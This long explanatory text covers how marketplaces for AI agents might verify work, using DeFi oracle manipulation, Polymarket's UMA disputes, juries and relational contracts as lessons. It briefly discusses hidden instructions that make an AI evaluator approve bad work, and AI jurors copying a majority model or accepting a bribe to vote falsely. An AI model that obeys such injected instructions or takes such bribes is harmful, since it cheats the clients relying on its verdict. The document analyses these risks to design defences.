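A client can rely less on its evaluator's intelligence if it gives the evaluator information that the provider lacks. In the labelling job, a person could label 50 of the messages in advance, and the client could compare those labels with the delivered file. This test would remain useful however good the provider's model became, as long as the provider couldn't find out which 50 messages the person had labelled.

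## Price feeds and their manipulation

Smart contracts were releasing money based on outside reports long before AI agents began to hire each other. Most of these reports are prices used by lending and trading contracts, known together as decentralized finance (DeFi).

A lending program lends some users' deposits to other users. It can't sue a borrower who disappears, so users must hand over collateral before borrowing, usually a different cryptocurrency worth more than the loan. For example, a program that lends up to 75% of the collateral's value would lend up to $750 against $1,000 of collateral. If the collateral's price falls too far, the program lets anyone repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation.

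If the program's price for the collateral is too high, a borrower can take out more than the collateral is worth and never repay, leaving depositors with the loss. This is like a false acceptance in the labelling job. If the price is too low, liquidators can take collateral from borrowers who did nothing wrong, which is like a false rejection.

### Where the price comes from

In *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, the security researcher samczsun sorts price oracles by whether the price comes from outside the blockchain or from an exchange on it, and by who can update the price. The table covers four common designs.

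| Design | What it resists | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One source reports the price | Manipulation of small exchanges that the source ignores | The source makes a mistake, or someone hacks or bribes it |
| Median of several reporters | Errors by fewer than half of the reporters | Most reporters rely on the same bad data |
| Current price in an exchange pool | False reports, since nobody has to report anything | Anyone with enough money can move the price for a moment |
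| Time-averaged price | Brief manipulation | The average lags behind when the true price moves fast |

The median is the middle value when the reports are in order. If five reporters give $99, $100, $100, $101 and $100,000, the median is $100 but the average is $20,080. Someone would have to corrupt three of the five reporters to move the median far. This protection needs at least three reports, because the median of two is their average.

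An exchange pool holds a stock of two currencies that anyone can trade against, and its price depends only on how much of each it holds. A lending program on the same blockchain can read that price directly. It can also average the price over time. As *ACon²* (2022) explains, the exchange keeps a running total C of its price, and the average between times t₀ and t₁ is

(C at t₁ − C at t₀) / (t₁ − t₀).

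Averaging prices over a longer period makes a feed harder to manipulate but less up to date. *ACon²* attributes a loss at the lending program Inverse Finance to a short averaging period.

Stablecoins are tokens designed to stay at $1, so some programs treat each one as worth $1 instead of looking up its price. Nobody can manipulate this fixed value, but it is wrong if the stablecoin collapses.

### What it costs to double a price

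Many pools use a constant-product rule, under which the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same after every trade, ignoring fees. Suppose such a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, so the product is one billion and the price is $1,000 per token. An attacker can double the price to $2,000 by paying in about $414,000 and taking out about 293 tokens, which leaves about 707 tokens and $1,414,000 in the pool.

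The attacker's loss depends on who trades next. If the attacker sells the 293 tokens back at once, they get back the $414,000, less about $2,000 in fees if the pool charges 0.3% per trade. If arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price differences between markets) trade first, they will sell their own tokens to the pool until its price is back to $1,000. The attacker is then left with 293 tokens worth about $293,000, a loss of $121,000.

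Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the general formulas. To multiply the price by r in a pool that holds y dollars, an attacker must pay in y(√r − 1). If arbitrageurs undo the change, the attacker loses

y(√r + 1/√r − 2).

An attacker doesn't need to own the $414,000, because a flash loan lets anyone borrow a large sum without collateral as long as they repay it within the same blockchain transaction. If they don't, the whole transaction is void, so the lender takes no risk.

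Suppose a lending program values collateral at the pool's current price and lends up to 75% of that value. The attacker buys 2,000 tokens elsewhere for $2 million and deposits them as collateral. Once the pool's price has doubled, the program values the tokens at $4 million and lends the attacker $3 million. The attacker keeps the loan and abandons the tokens, gaining $1 million, which far exceeds the cost of the manipulation, whether that is $2,000 or $121,000.

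Müller and colleagues therefore want distorting a price to cost much more than anyone could gain from it, the same condition that applied to bribing an evaluator. Averaging the price over time can raise the cost enough. Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds, so half an hour contains 150 blocks. Doubling the price for one block would move the half-hour average by less than 1%. To double the average through a single block, the attacker would have to multiply the pool's price by 151. That takes $11.3 million, of which the attacker loses about $10.4 million if arbitrageurs trade next. *ACon²* warns that attackers can reduce this cost by colluding with the miners who decide which transactions go into a block.

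The program could also combine prices from several pools. With five pools of the same size and no arbitrage between them, an attacker must move three pools to double the median price, at a loss of $364,000. Doubling the average costs more, about $607,000, because the cheapest way is to move all five. But the average is cheaper to distort by a large factor, because the cost of moving a pool grows more slowly than its price. An attacker can multiply the average by 100 for about $20 million by pushing one pool to an extreme price, while multiplying the median by 100 costs $24 million.

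### When the data is wrong

In 2019, a mistake in one data source disrupted Synthetix, a program for trading tokens that track currencies and commodities. By Synthetix's account, its oracle collected prices from several commercial services and discarded outliers. An outage had left only two services reporting the Korean won when one of them began reporting a price 1,000 times too high. The oracle averaged the two and got about 500 times the right price.

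A trading bot used the error to make more than $1 billion on paper in under an hour. Synthetix halted trading, and users avoided the loss because the bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades in exchange for a reward.

In November 2025, a price feed from the oracle network Chainlink valued one wrsETH token at about $5.8 billion, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. An attacker exploited the error within 30 seconds and left the lending program Moonwell with $3.7 million of bad debt, meaning loans that the collateral doesn't cover.

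In September 2026, wrong prices hurt borrowers at another lending program, Vesu. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that a brief fault in the oracle triggered the liquidation of 47 loans, although Vesu's contracts worked as intended.

Attackers can also forge price reports. In July 2026, someone broke into computers that the trading program Ostium ran outside the blockchain and used them to submit false Bitcoin prices. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* puts the loss at $23.75 million, borne by the people who supplied the money traders bet against. The same month, an attacker exploited a flaw in the program that checked price reports for Bonzo Lend and borrowed about $9 million against a token with a greatly inflated price, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit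 for $9 million*.

### When the price is real but someone has moved it

In 2019, samczsun found that the lending program bZx would accept almost any price on an exchange called Kyber. In a simulated attack, an offer to buy a single WAX token for 10 ETH, Ethereum's currency, raised the token's price from almost nothing to 10 ETH. The attacker could then borrow against nearly worthless WAX, cancel the offer and keep a profit of about 1,200 ETH. bZx then limited which tokens it accepted as collateral, but samczsun found a similar attack using one of the approved tokens. In February 2020, attackers used flash loans and distorted prices to take money from bZx.

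The best-known case is Mango Markets, a trading and lending program. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, on other exchanges and used the inflated value to borrow about $110 million that other customers had deposited. He argued that the program's rules allowed this. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, in what the US Justice Department called its first case of open-market cryptocurrency manipulation.

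In May 2025, a judge vacated two of Eisenberg's convictions and acquitted him on the third charge, leaving prosecutors to decide whether to retry the first two (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). The judge found too little connection between the alleged crimes and New York, where the trial took place. On the wire fraud charge, he also found that Eisenberg hadn't made a material false statement (Venable, *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*, 2025). These grounds were narrower than a ruling that the trades were lawful because Mango's code allowed them. The judge didn't treat the code as relevant to whether the trades on other exchanges were lawful (WilmerHale, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, 2025).

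In August 2026, an attacker pushed up the price of MAMO, a token with little trading, borrowed against it at Moonwell and abandoned the collateral. White's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* lists this attack alongside Moonwell's earlier losses. The attacker had plenty of money, so a ban on flash loans wouldn't have stopped the attack.

A month later, another attacker set up a small exchange pool with a rigged price for NSTR, the token of the lending program Nostra. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) describes an oracle that blended this price with a correct one instead of rejecting the pair, much as Synthetix's oracle had done in 2019. The blended price was about 8,306 times too high. The attacker borrowed $3.5 million against tokens worth roughly $421 by one estimate. All the NSTR in circulation was worth only about $550,000, so a limit on total loans against it would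 have prevented most of the loss.

### When the program watches the wrong market

A genuine price can still be the wrong one to use. During the market crash of October 10, 2025, the stablecoin USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Armani (2025) reports in *Dune Digest 032* that USDe stayed close to $1 on the busiest blockchain exchanges. Critics blamed Binance for valuing customers' collateral at the price on its own exchange.

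Arbitrageurs would normally have bought the cheap USDe on Binance and sold it elsewhere until the prices matched. Oramas (2025) reports in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg* that the strain on Binance's systems hampered such trades. Arbitrage therefore failed to correct the price while liquidations depended on it.

Binance covered much of the damage, which a smart contract with no company behind it could not have done. It paid $283 million to users who had lost money on USDe and two other tokens, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*. It then promised another $300 million to customers whose positions it had liquidated, as Bloomberg Law's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports.

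### When someone sets up the feed incorrectly

Moonwell lost money in February 2026 because its program mispriced cbETH, a token that represents a claim on ETH. The program should have multiplied cbETH's value in ETH, about 1.12, by the dollar price of ETH. It skipped that step and valued a $2,200 token at $1.12. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) describes how bots repaid tiny debts and took large amounts of collateral, which left $1.78 million of bad debt.

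About 181 borrowers lost more than that, a net $2.68 million, according to a summary of the recovery plan on the website of the exchange MEXC. Moonwell proposed to repay $310,000 at once and the rest out of its income over the following year. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an incident database entry, names the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author of the faulty code.

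Even a small pricing error can be expensive when many loans are close to their limit. In March 2026, Aave, a large lending program, valued one token 2.85% too low because a safeguard that limits how fast certain prices can rise had the wrong settings. The error triggered $26 million in liquidations, according to *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026). Aave had no bad debt and planned to compensate borrowers from its treasury.

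### Total losses and better defences

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for losses from bad prices alone. The closest figures come from Tim Hall and Remo Stieger's study of flash-loan attacks, summarized in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026). Hall and Stieger found 72 such attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion, or 18% of the $6.568 billion lost to all successful attacks on DeFi programs in that period.

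Manipulated prices accounted for 72% of the flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 45% afterwards. The rest came from flaws in the programs' own logic. The drop suggests that defences against price manipulation improved, although attackers may also have found easier targets. The study leaves out losses from wrong data, faulty settings, and price manipulation with the attacker's own money.

Most of the defences limit how much a program will believe or how much it will lend:

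- The exchange DDEX, where samczsun found a flaw like the one at bZx, stopped accepting any price for the stablecoin DAI outside the range from $0.95 to $1.05.
- After the August 2026 attack, Moonwell cut its borrowing limits to almost zero, as Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, reports. A low limit on MAMO beforehand would have been more useful.
- Binance switched to valuing tokens that represent a claim on another currency by the amount they can be exchanged for, instead of their market price. This avoids panic prices but could overvalue a token if the exchange stopped working.
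- Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, would use secure hardware to confirm where a price came from. This helps against forged reports like those at Ostium, but a price that someone has manipulated on a real exchange is still authentic.

Moonwell lost about $14 million within ten months to oracle problems with three separate causes: wrong data, a faulty formula and a manipulated market. A defence against one would have done little to prevent the others. Each new safeguard also adds a setting that someone can get wrong, as happened at Aave.

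### How a single job differs from a price

Many exchanges trade ETH at the same time, so an oracle can compare their prices. But in the labelling job, only one provider has labelled the 10,000 messages. Ordering the whole job from five providers and taking the most common label for each message would cost the client at least $300 for labels worth $110.

The client could use this method on a sample by having five different models label 50 messages and using the majority answers as the answer key. At $0.006 per label, this would cost about $1.50. Like the median of five price reports, the answer key would be wrong if most of its sources shared a mistake.

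A bad price is also easier to recognize than a bad verdict. A program can reject a price that is 8,306 times higher than it was an hour ago, but an approval for bad labels looks just like an approval for good ones. A pattern across many jobs, such as an evaluator suddenly approving everything, might reveal a problem, but only after the evaluator has released some of the money.

The cost of an attack is also harder to estimate for an AI evaluator than for a price feed. Anyone can look up how much money an exchange pool holds and calculate what it would cost to double the price. There is no such formula for the cost of finding a hidden instruction that makes an AI evaluator approve a file, so a client can't know whether a $100 payment is below that cost or far above it.

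A single job offers a much smaller prize, so many attacks that would be worth planning for $9 million aren't worth the trouble. An attacker who corrupts the verdict on the labelling job gains at most $100 plus the deposit, all of it from the other party to the contract. A false price, by contrast, can empty a lending program that holds the savings of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the loan.

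This advantage disappears if the same trick works on every job an evaluator judges. Across 50,000 jobs at $100 each, $5 million would be at risk, more than Nostra lost. A marketplace could limit this risk by capping the total that any one evaluator can release in a day, much as lending programs limit loans against a risky token.

Markets have another protection that jobs lack. When an attacker doubles the price in the example pool, arbitrageurs earn $121,000 by correcting it, and they don't need permission or a stake in the lending program. Nobody outside the labelling job earns anything by correcting a false verdict unless the contract pays them to challenge it.

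## Settling disputed facts by bond and token vote

An optimistic oracle pays outsiders to correct false reports. It accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a time limit, in which case a vote decides. The best-known example is UMA, which settles bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on questions such as whether two countries will sign a peace deal. Nearly 2,000 Polymarket contracts went through this dispute process in one year, according to a Bloomberg analysis described by Outlook Money.

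### From a proposed answer to a vote

A winning token on Polymarket pays $1 and a losing token pays nothing, so somebody has to report which side won. Polymarket's documentation lists these steps.

1. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
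3. After a dispute, a second round of proposals begins. If nobody disputes the new answer, it settles the market.
4. After a second dispute, the question goes to people who hold UMA's own cryptocurrency. They debate it on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.

An undisputed market settles about two hours after the proposal, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days.

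The reward for proposing an answer can be tiny. PolymarketGuide's *Proposal* gives an example in which a proposer risks $750 to earn $2. That proposer has to be right about 99.7% of the time to break even, so it makes sense to propose only obvious answers. This keeps the system cheap, because nobody has to pay for a vote on an obvious fact such as who won the Super Bowl.

### Why voters earn more by agreeing

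Each UMA token carries one vote. Voters must lock up their tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit some of them to the winners (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*).

UMA rewards voters for matching the majority, because rewarding them for being right would require already having the right answer. If each voter expects the others to tell the truth, telling the truth is the safest way to match them. Game theorists call an answer that people settle on this way a focal point.

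Voters can also converge on a focal point other than the truth. In March 2026, traders had $12 million of contracts on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Late in the month, a holder of roughly 10% of the votes announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the market price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents although there was no fresh news. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Devor reports that dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as No.

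Some of those voters may have found Polymarket's statement persuasive. But even a voter who disagreed with it had a financial reason to switch, because the statement made No the likely winner.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a more serious weakness in 2015. Suppose a voter earns $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises to pay $11 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. The table shows what one voter earns.

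| This voter's choice | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | $10 | $0 |
| The lie, without the promise | $0 | $10 |
| The lie, with the promise | $11 | $10 |

With the promise in place, a voter earns more by voting for the lie, however the others vote. If everyone does so, the lie wins and the attacker pays nothing. To make the promise believable, the attacker needs enough money to cover it, $11,000 for 1,000 voters, and can lock that money in a smart contract to prove it is there. If voters also lose part of their deposits for voting with the minority, the attacker has to promise to cover that loss too.

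UMA's voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, which makes copying harder. Sealing the votes doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker can check the revealed votes before paying. A better defence is that voters own the oracle's tokens, which would lose value if people stopped trusting its verdicts. But someone who owns a thousandth of the tokens bears only a thousandth of that loss.

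### Juries and forks

Kleros, an arbitration service that runs on Ethereum, uses small juries. People who want to serve put up tokens, and the program draws jurors at random, favoring those who put up more. Jurors in the majority receive fees and some of the minority's tokens. The losing party can pay for an appeal to a larger jury, typically twice the size plus one, so a jury of three grows to seven on the first appeal and fifteen on the second.

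The final ruling determines what jurors in every earlier round earn, so an attacker who bribes the first three jurors gains little if the honest party can afford to appeal. Kleros's designers had paid work in mind from the start, and one of their examples is a client who refuses to pay a programmer for a website.

Augur, an older prediction market, settles disputes as a last resort by splitting the whole system into separate versions, one for each possible answer. Each challenge to an answer requires a larger bond than the one before, and the split happens if a bond reaches 2.5% of all Augur's tokens. Token holders then have up to 60 days to choose which version to move their tokens to. Augur's designers expect traders to use the version with the true answer, which would leave tokens in the other versions nearly worthless.

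This is called a fork, and it makes buying a majority of the tokens much less useful, because the honest minority can leave. But a fork disrupts every market on the system, and it works only if outsiders can tell which version is correct. Millions of people can find out who won an election, but very few could find out whether a provider labelled 10,000 private messages correctly, and they would have little reason to try.

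Augur also charges people for asking unclear questions. *Augur* (2015) describes a "validity bond" that a market's creator puts up and loses if the market turns out to be invalid. The size of the bond depends on how many recent markets were invalid. A marketplace for AI agents could copy this by making clients put up a few dollars that they lose if a jury finds their task description too vague to apply.

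### The checker's problem

None of these votes happens unless somebody notices a false answer and challenges it. Suppose checking an answer costs $5 of somebody's time. Under UMA's usual rule, a successful challenger gets back its own bond and half of the proposer's, so it earns $375 if the bond is $750. If a proportion p of the answers are false, checking one answer earns on average

375p − 5,

which is positive only if p is more than 5/375, or about 1.3%.

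If proposers are more honest than this, checkers lose money and stop checking. Lying then becomes safe, so some proposers start to lie, and checking becomes profitable again. Suppose a proposer gains G dollars from a false answer that nobody challenges, and somebody checks with probability c. Lying stops being profitable when

(1 − c)G ≤ 750c, or c ≥ G/(G + 750).

A 12% chance of a check is enough to deter a false answer that would gain $100, but a gain of $10,000 requires a 93% chance. In the long run, about 1.3% of answers will be false in both cases, because that rate depends only on what checking costs and earns. A bond of $7,500 would lower the rate to 0.13%.

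The proposed remedy in Truebit, the system that settles disputes about a computation by running a single step, is to sometimes submit a wrong result on purpose and pay a prize to whoever catches it. This gives checkers a reason to keep checking, but someone has to fund the prizes. If 1.3% of answers were deliberate errors and each earned a checker $375, the prizes would average about $5 per answer, which is about what the checks cost.

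Challengers also have to worry about the vote. If voters wrongly reject a correct challenge with probability w, the challenger's average gain is

375(1 − w) − 750w,

which falls to zero when w is one-third. When a question is ambiguous enough for voters to go either way, nobody should challenge an answer just for the bounty.

Most of the motive to check answers probably comes from the bets themselves. A trader holding 10,000 tokens that should have paid out can recover $10,000 by overturning a false answer, much more than $375. But a trader whose 10,000 tokens correctly lost would gain just as much by overturning a true answer.

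### Voters with money on the result

Traders can also buy UMA tokens and vote on their own bets. Devor, writing for Barron's, reviewed a random sample of 50 Polymarket predictions that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the market they were judging, and in every case they voted the way they had bet.

This doesn't prove that the voters were dishonest, since someone who sincerely believes that Trump spoke to Xi would both bet on Yes and vote Yes. But trading continues during the vote, so a large voter can buy tokens before announcing its vote.

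UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicting votes were too small to change any result. Polymarket replied that voters who choose the wrong answer lose some of their tokens, which discourages them from voting against verifiable facts. This penalty only deters false votes if the true answer is likely to win and the penalty exceeds what a voter would make on the bet.

Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that a separate Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had a direct stake in the outcome in roughly one dispute in five, compared with 72% of Barron's sample. The two newspapers looked at different sets of disputes and may have linked voters to bets in different ways.

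The Journal also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes. According to *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026), about 8% of recent votes came from UMA.rocks, a startup that pools people's tokens and has a committee vote with them. UMA.rocks dismissed a committee member known as "Scout" over allegations of manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but admitted to routinely voting on markets while betting on them, and argued that the alternative is voters who have no conflict of interest but spend "five minutes max" on research.

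The voters have the same problem as the checker. A voter with $500 of tokens at stake gains very little from an hour of careful reading, while one with a $50,000 bet on the outcome will read everything but wants a particular answer.

Polymarket points out that only 0.21% of its markets went to a UMA vote over 12 months, but disputed markets tend to be large, so their share of the money traded is higher. Bloomberg counted 230 markets settled by vote in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in total trading. ReadOn puts Polymarket's total trading for the first quarter of 2026 at $26.2 billion, or about $8.7 billion a month. On these figures, trading in the disputed markets equaled more than a tenth of an average month's trading.

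The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the top ten voters held about 6.5 million UMA, roughly 30% of the tokens in an average vote, which implies an average turnout of about 22 million tokens. To outvote everyone else, an attacker would need to buy at least that many, which would cost about $11 million at the May 2026 price of 51 cents. Buying so many would push up the price, but the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards. Persuading a few of the largest holders would probably be cheaper.

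### Four disputes

The table shows four well-known disputes. Trading volume overstates what each vote was worth, because it counts the same token every time someone sells it.

| Market | Trading volume | What traders disagreed about | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine minerals deal, March 2025 | $7 million | Whether a deal existed | Possible corrupt voting |
| Zelenskyy's suit, summer 2025 | $242 million | Whether his outfit was a suit | Ambiguous terms |
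| Strategy's bitcoin sale, June 2026 | Over $60 million | Whether a sale in May counted if the company disclosed it in June | Late evidence |
| US–Iran peace deal, June 2026 | Over $120 million on one deadline | Whether an agreement was "permanent" | Ambiguous terms |

The minerals market was a bet on whether Ukraine would sign a mineral deal with Trump. It settled as Yes although no agreement existed. This verdict contradicted the facts more clearly than those in the other three disputes. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that a single wallet cast about a quarter of the votes. The size of that holding doesn't establish the voter's motive. Polymarket called the result "unprecedented" but gave no refunds.

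According to Devor, Polymarket handled at least one other verdict differently, refunding traders after announcing that UMA had got the result wrong. Traders can't tell in advance which response to expect.

In the suit market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in an outfit that many news reports called a suit. A proposer answered Yes on July 1, but after several disputes the market settled as No. UMA had already decided in May that a similar outfit didn't count. The Defiant quotes a menswear expert who said the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

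Some losing traders accused large UMA holders of manipulation. Lambur denied it, and The Defiant found no proof. Honest voters could have reached the same verdict because they had a precedent, and anyone who expected other voters to follow it had a reason to follow it too.

Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, would sell any of it by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 and disclosed the sale on June 1. Traders challenged two proposed No answers and sent the question to a vote (The Defiant, *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*, 2026).

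The disagreement was about whether evidence that appeared after the deadline could prove an event before it. Nobody disputed when the sale took place. Polymarket told voters that such evidence could not count, and Yes was trading at 12 cents as the vote approached. One trader had bet $19,610 on Yes and would have made about $200,000 if the market had settled that way. Two other markets on the same question, with deadlines of June 30 and December 31, had already settled as Yes without dispute.

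A clause setting two dates, one for the event and a later one for the evidence, would have prevented this argument. The labelling job needs a similar clause, because wrong labels may be discovered only when another system starts using them. If the contract gives the client a week after delivery to complain, it should also specify whether an error the client finds on the eighth day counts.

Traders in the Iran market bet on whether there would be a "permanent peace deal" by June 15, 2026. To count, an agreement had to state or otherwise make clear that fighting between the two countries was over or would stop for good. Shortly before the deadline, the two countries announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. This left traders arguing over the word "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

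While the vote was still open, more than 99% of the voting power had backed Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal market*. Struct (2026) later listed the June 15 contract at 100% Yes. Voters who are paid to match the majority have a reason to join whichever side is ahead, so such a lopsided vote doesn't mean the terms were clear. Dina reports that nine holders controlled half of the voting power.

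Voters who were harder to corrupt might have prevented the result in the minerals market, but they wouldn't have settled what counts as a suit or a permanent peace, because the people who wrote those questions hadn't specified it.

### Fewer proposers and more administrators

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a change that allows only selected accounts to propose answers for Polymarket, though anyone can still dispute an answer. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs (the organisation behind UMA) and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy.

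The change mainly addresses careless proposals. Inexperienced users often proposed answers too early, which cost them their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days. The change does not affect who votes. Critics told The Block that clearer market rules would help more.

Polymarket has also intervened more often. PolymarketGuide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* (2025) describes how Polymarket has shifted away from UMA after several embarrassing results and is issuing more clarifications than ever. According to PolymarketGuide's *Oracles*, Polymarket's own staff settle the markets on its separate US platform.

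Polymarket's newer contracts give administrators a larger formal role. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, audited the program that connects these contracts to UMA in July 2026. A market now goes through these stages:

- Polymarket registers the question and its rules. UMA's own software then opens a request for an answer and sets the reward, the bond and the time limit.
- A proposer posts an answer and a bond. Administrators can limit who may propose, for all markets or a single one.
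- If nobody disputes the answer in time, an authorised account still has to confirm it before the market settles.
- After a dispute, the program normally opens a new request. UMA's voters still decide the old one, but the market follows the newest request and ignores that vote.

OpenZeppelin's audit found no critical or high-severity flaws, but it assumes that all authorised accounts act honestly. The program also sets no limit on how long a market can remain unsettled. If a request gets stuck, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle the market directly.

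Polymarket's late-2026 list of contracts includes a central program, OracleAggregator, that collects results from several approved sources and passes on the final result. Polymarket settles questions about cryptocurrency prices without UMA, by comparing two time-averaged prices from the oracle network Chainlink, so the same data always gives the same answer. According to its changelog, Polymarket lengthened the averaging period for its five-minute markets from 30 to 60 seconds in August 2026.

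Rival exchanges have avoided token votes. Kalshi has the final say on its markets, under rules it files with a US regulator. On Hyperliquid, the computers that run the blockchain settle markets using automated news software, The Defiant reports. Hyperliquid's method removes voters who have bet on the result, but the software would still have needed some way to decide whether the Iran agreement was permanent.

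### A jury for the labelling job

An optimistic process could suit the labelling job well. The provider would deliver its file and claim the $100, and the client would have a day to object. The client already has a reason to check, because it gets its money back if it proves the labels are bad, and checking 50 labels costs only 30 cents.

UMA's usual $750 bond would be far too expensive, at more than seven times the price of the job. A small jury would be more practical. If three people each earn $22 for spending an hour on a dispute, and the loser pays them, the loser's bill is $66. That is more than the $50 of value the deal creates, but if only one job in a hundred leads to a dispute, the cost averages 66 cents per job.

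The jury wouldn't need to be especially accurate to make justified challenges profitable and false ones unprofitable. If it reaches the wrong verdict with probability w, a client who challenges good work gains $100 with probability w and otherwise loses $66, which loses money on average if w is below about 40%. At the same error rates, a client who challenges bad work makes money on average, gaining $100 with probability 1 − w and otherwise losing $66.

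This calculation treats the jury's mistakes as random. A client that can predict them will challenge good files that the jury will reject, and a provider that can predict them will deliver bad files that the jury will pass.

Privacy is another obstacle, because UMA's voters discuss their evidence on Discord, where the client can't post its customers' messages. The client would have to remove personal details from a sample of messages or use jurors who have agreed to keep them confidential. Either option reduces the number of people who could notice a bad verdict.

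AI jurors would cost cents instead of dollars and could decide within minutes, but paying them to agree with each other could make them less accurate. Suppose the provider takes the shortcut of using a small, cheap model, and four of five AI jurors check ten labels with the same model. The labels all match, so they vote to approve the file. The fifth juror uses a better model, finds two mistakes, votes to reject the file and loses part of its deposit for disagreeing with the majority.

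The owner of the fifth juror would earn more by switching to the cheap model as well. Rewards for matching the majority therefore push jurors to adopt the most common model, along with its mistakes. Neither choosing jurors at random nor appealing to a larger jury would help if most of the candidates run on that model.

AI jurors may be more vulnerable to Buterin's attack than people are. Many human voters would ignore a strange offer from an anonymous account, or refuse it on principle. An agent whose owner has told it only to maximise its earnings could find the offer, confirm that the money is there and accept it before the vote closes.

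A marketplace could instead pay jurors partly for their accuracy on cases with known answers. One case in ten might use a file that people had already checked by hand, without jurors knowing which. A juror that copied a wrong answer from the cheap model would lose money on those cases, even if most other jurors gave the same answer. Somebody would have to pay for the hand-checked files and keep replacing them, because jurors would learn to recognise any file that came up too often.

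## Reputation, insurance and law as a backstop

A provider that could get a bad file past any evaluator or jury may still do careful work, because it wants the client's next job. Economists call an agreement a relational contract when the parties keep it for the sake of future business. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed these contracts in papers from 1994 and 2002, and Jonathan Levin worked out the best form for such contracts in 2003.

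A relational contract requires that the client can observe quality, but not that a third party can verify it. The client can judge the labels for itself, for instance by relabelling 50 of them, and then decide whether to come back.

### What the next job is worth

Suppose the client pays $100 for any complete file but never again hires a provider whose labels turn out to be bad. Honest work earns the provider $40 a job. The shortcut earns $90, which is $50 more, but only once.

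Write δ for the continuation weight, the value to the provider of a dollar from the next job compared with a dollar now. It is lower if the next job may never come or if the provider is impatient. Honest work pays at least as well as the shortcut if

40δ + 40δ² + 40δ³ + … = 40δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 50,

so δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. A perfectly patient provider would need a 56% chance, after each job, of getting another.

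Levin showed that the total value of the relationship limits what such an agreement can achieve, so it helps to put both parties' future gains at risk. For example, the escrow program could release $90 when a complete file arrives, and the client could pay the last $10 after checking a sample. Nobody can force the client to pay it, but if the provider stops working for clients that refuse, a client that does so loses its $10 gain on every later job. A weight of 0.5 is then enough to keep both sides honest.

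Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found that a better formal contract can undermine a relational one. Suppose a provider that loses the client's trust can still work for it through escrow, with an evaluator that rejects 90% of bad files and 10% of good ones. Honest work through escrow earns $30 per job on average, only $10 less than it would with the client's trust. The provider must then put a weight of at least 0.83 on future earnings to stay honest.

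### Late discovery and new names

If the client discovers the wrong labels only after k bad files, the provider collects $90 for each one, and the condition for honesty becomes δᵏ ≥ 5/9.

| Bad files before the client finds out | Continuation weight needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

This is a particular problem with AI agents, which could complete 20 jobs in the time a client takes to review the first.

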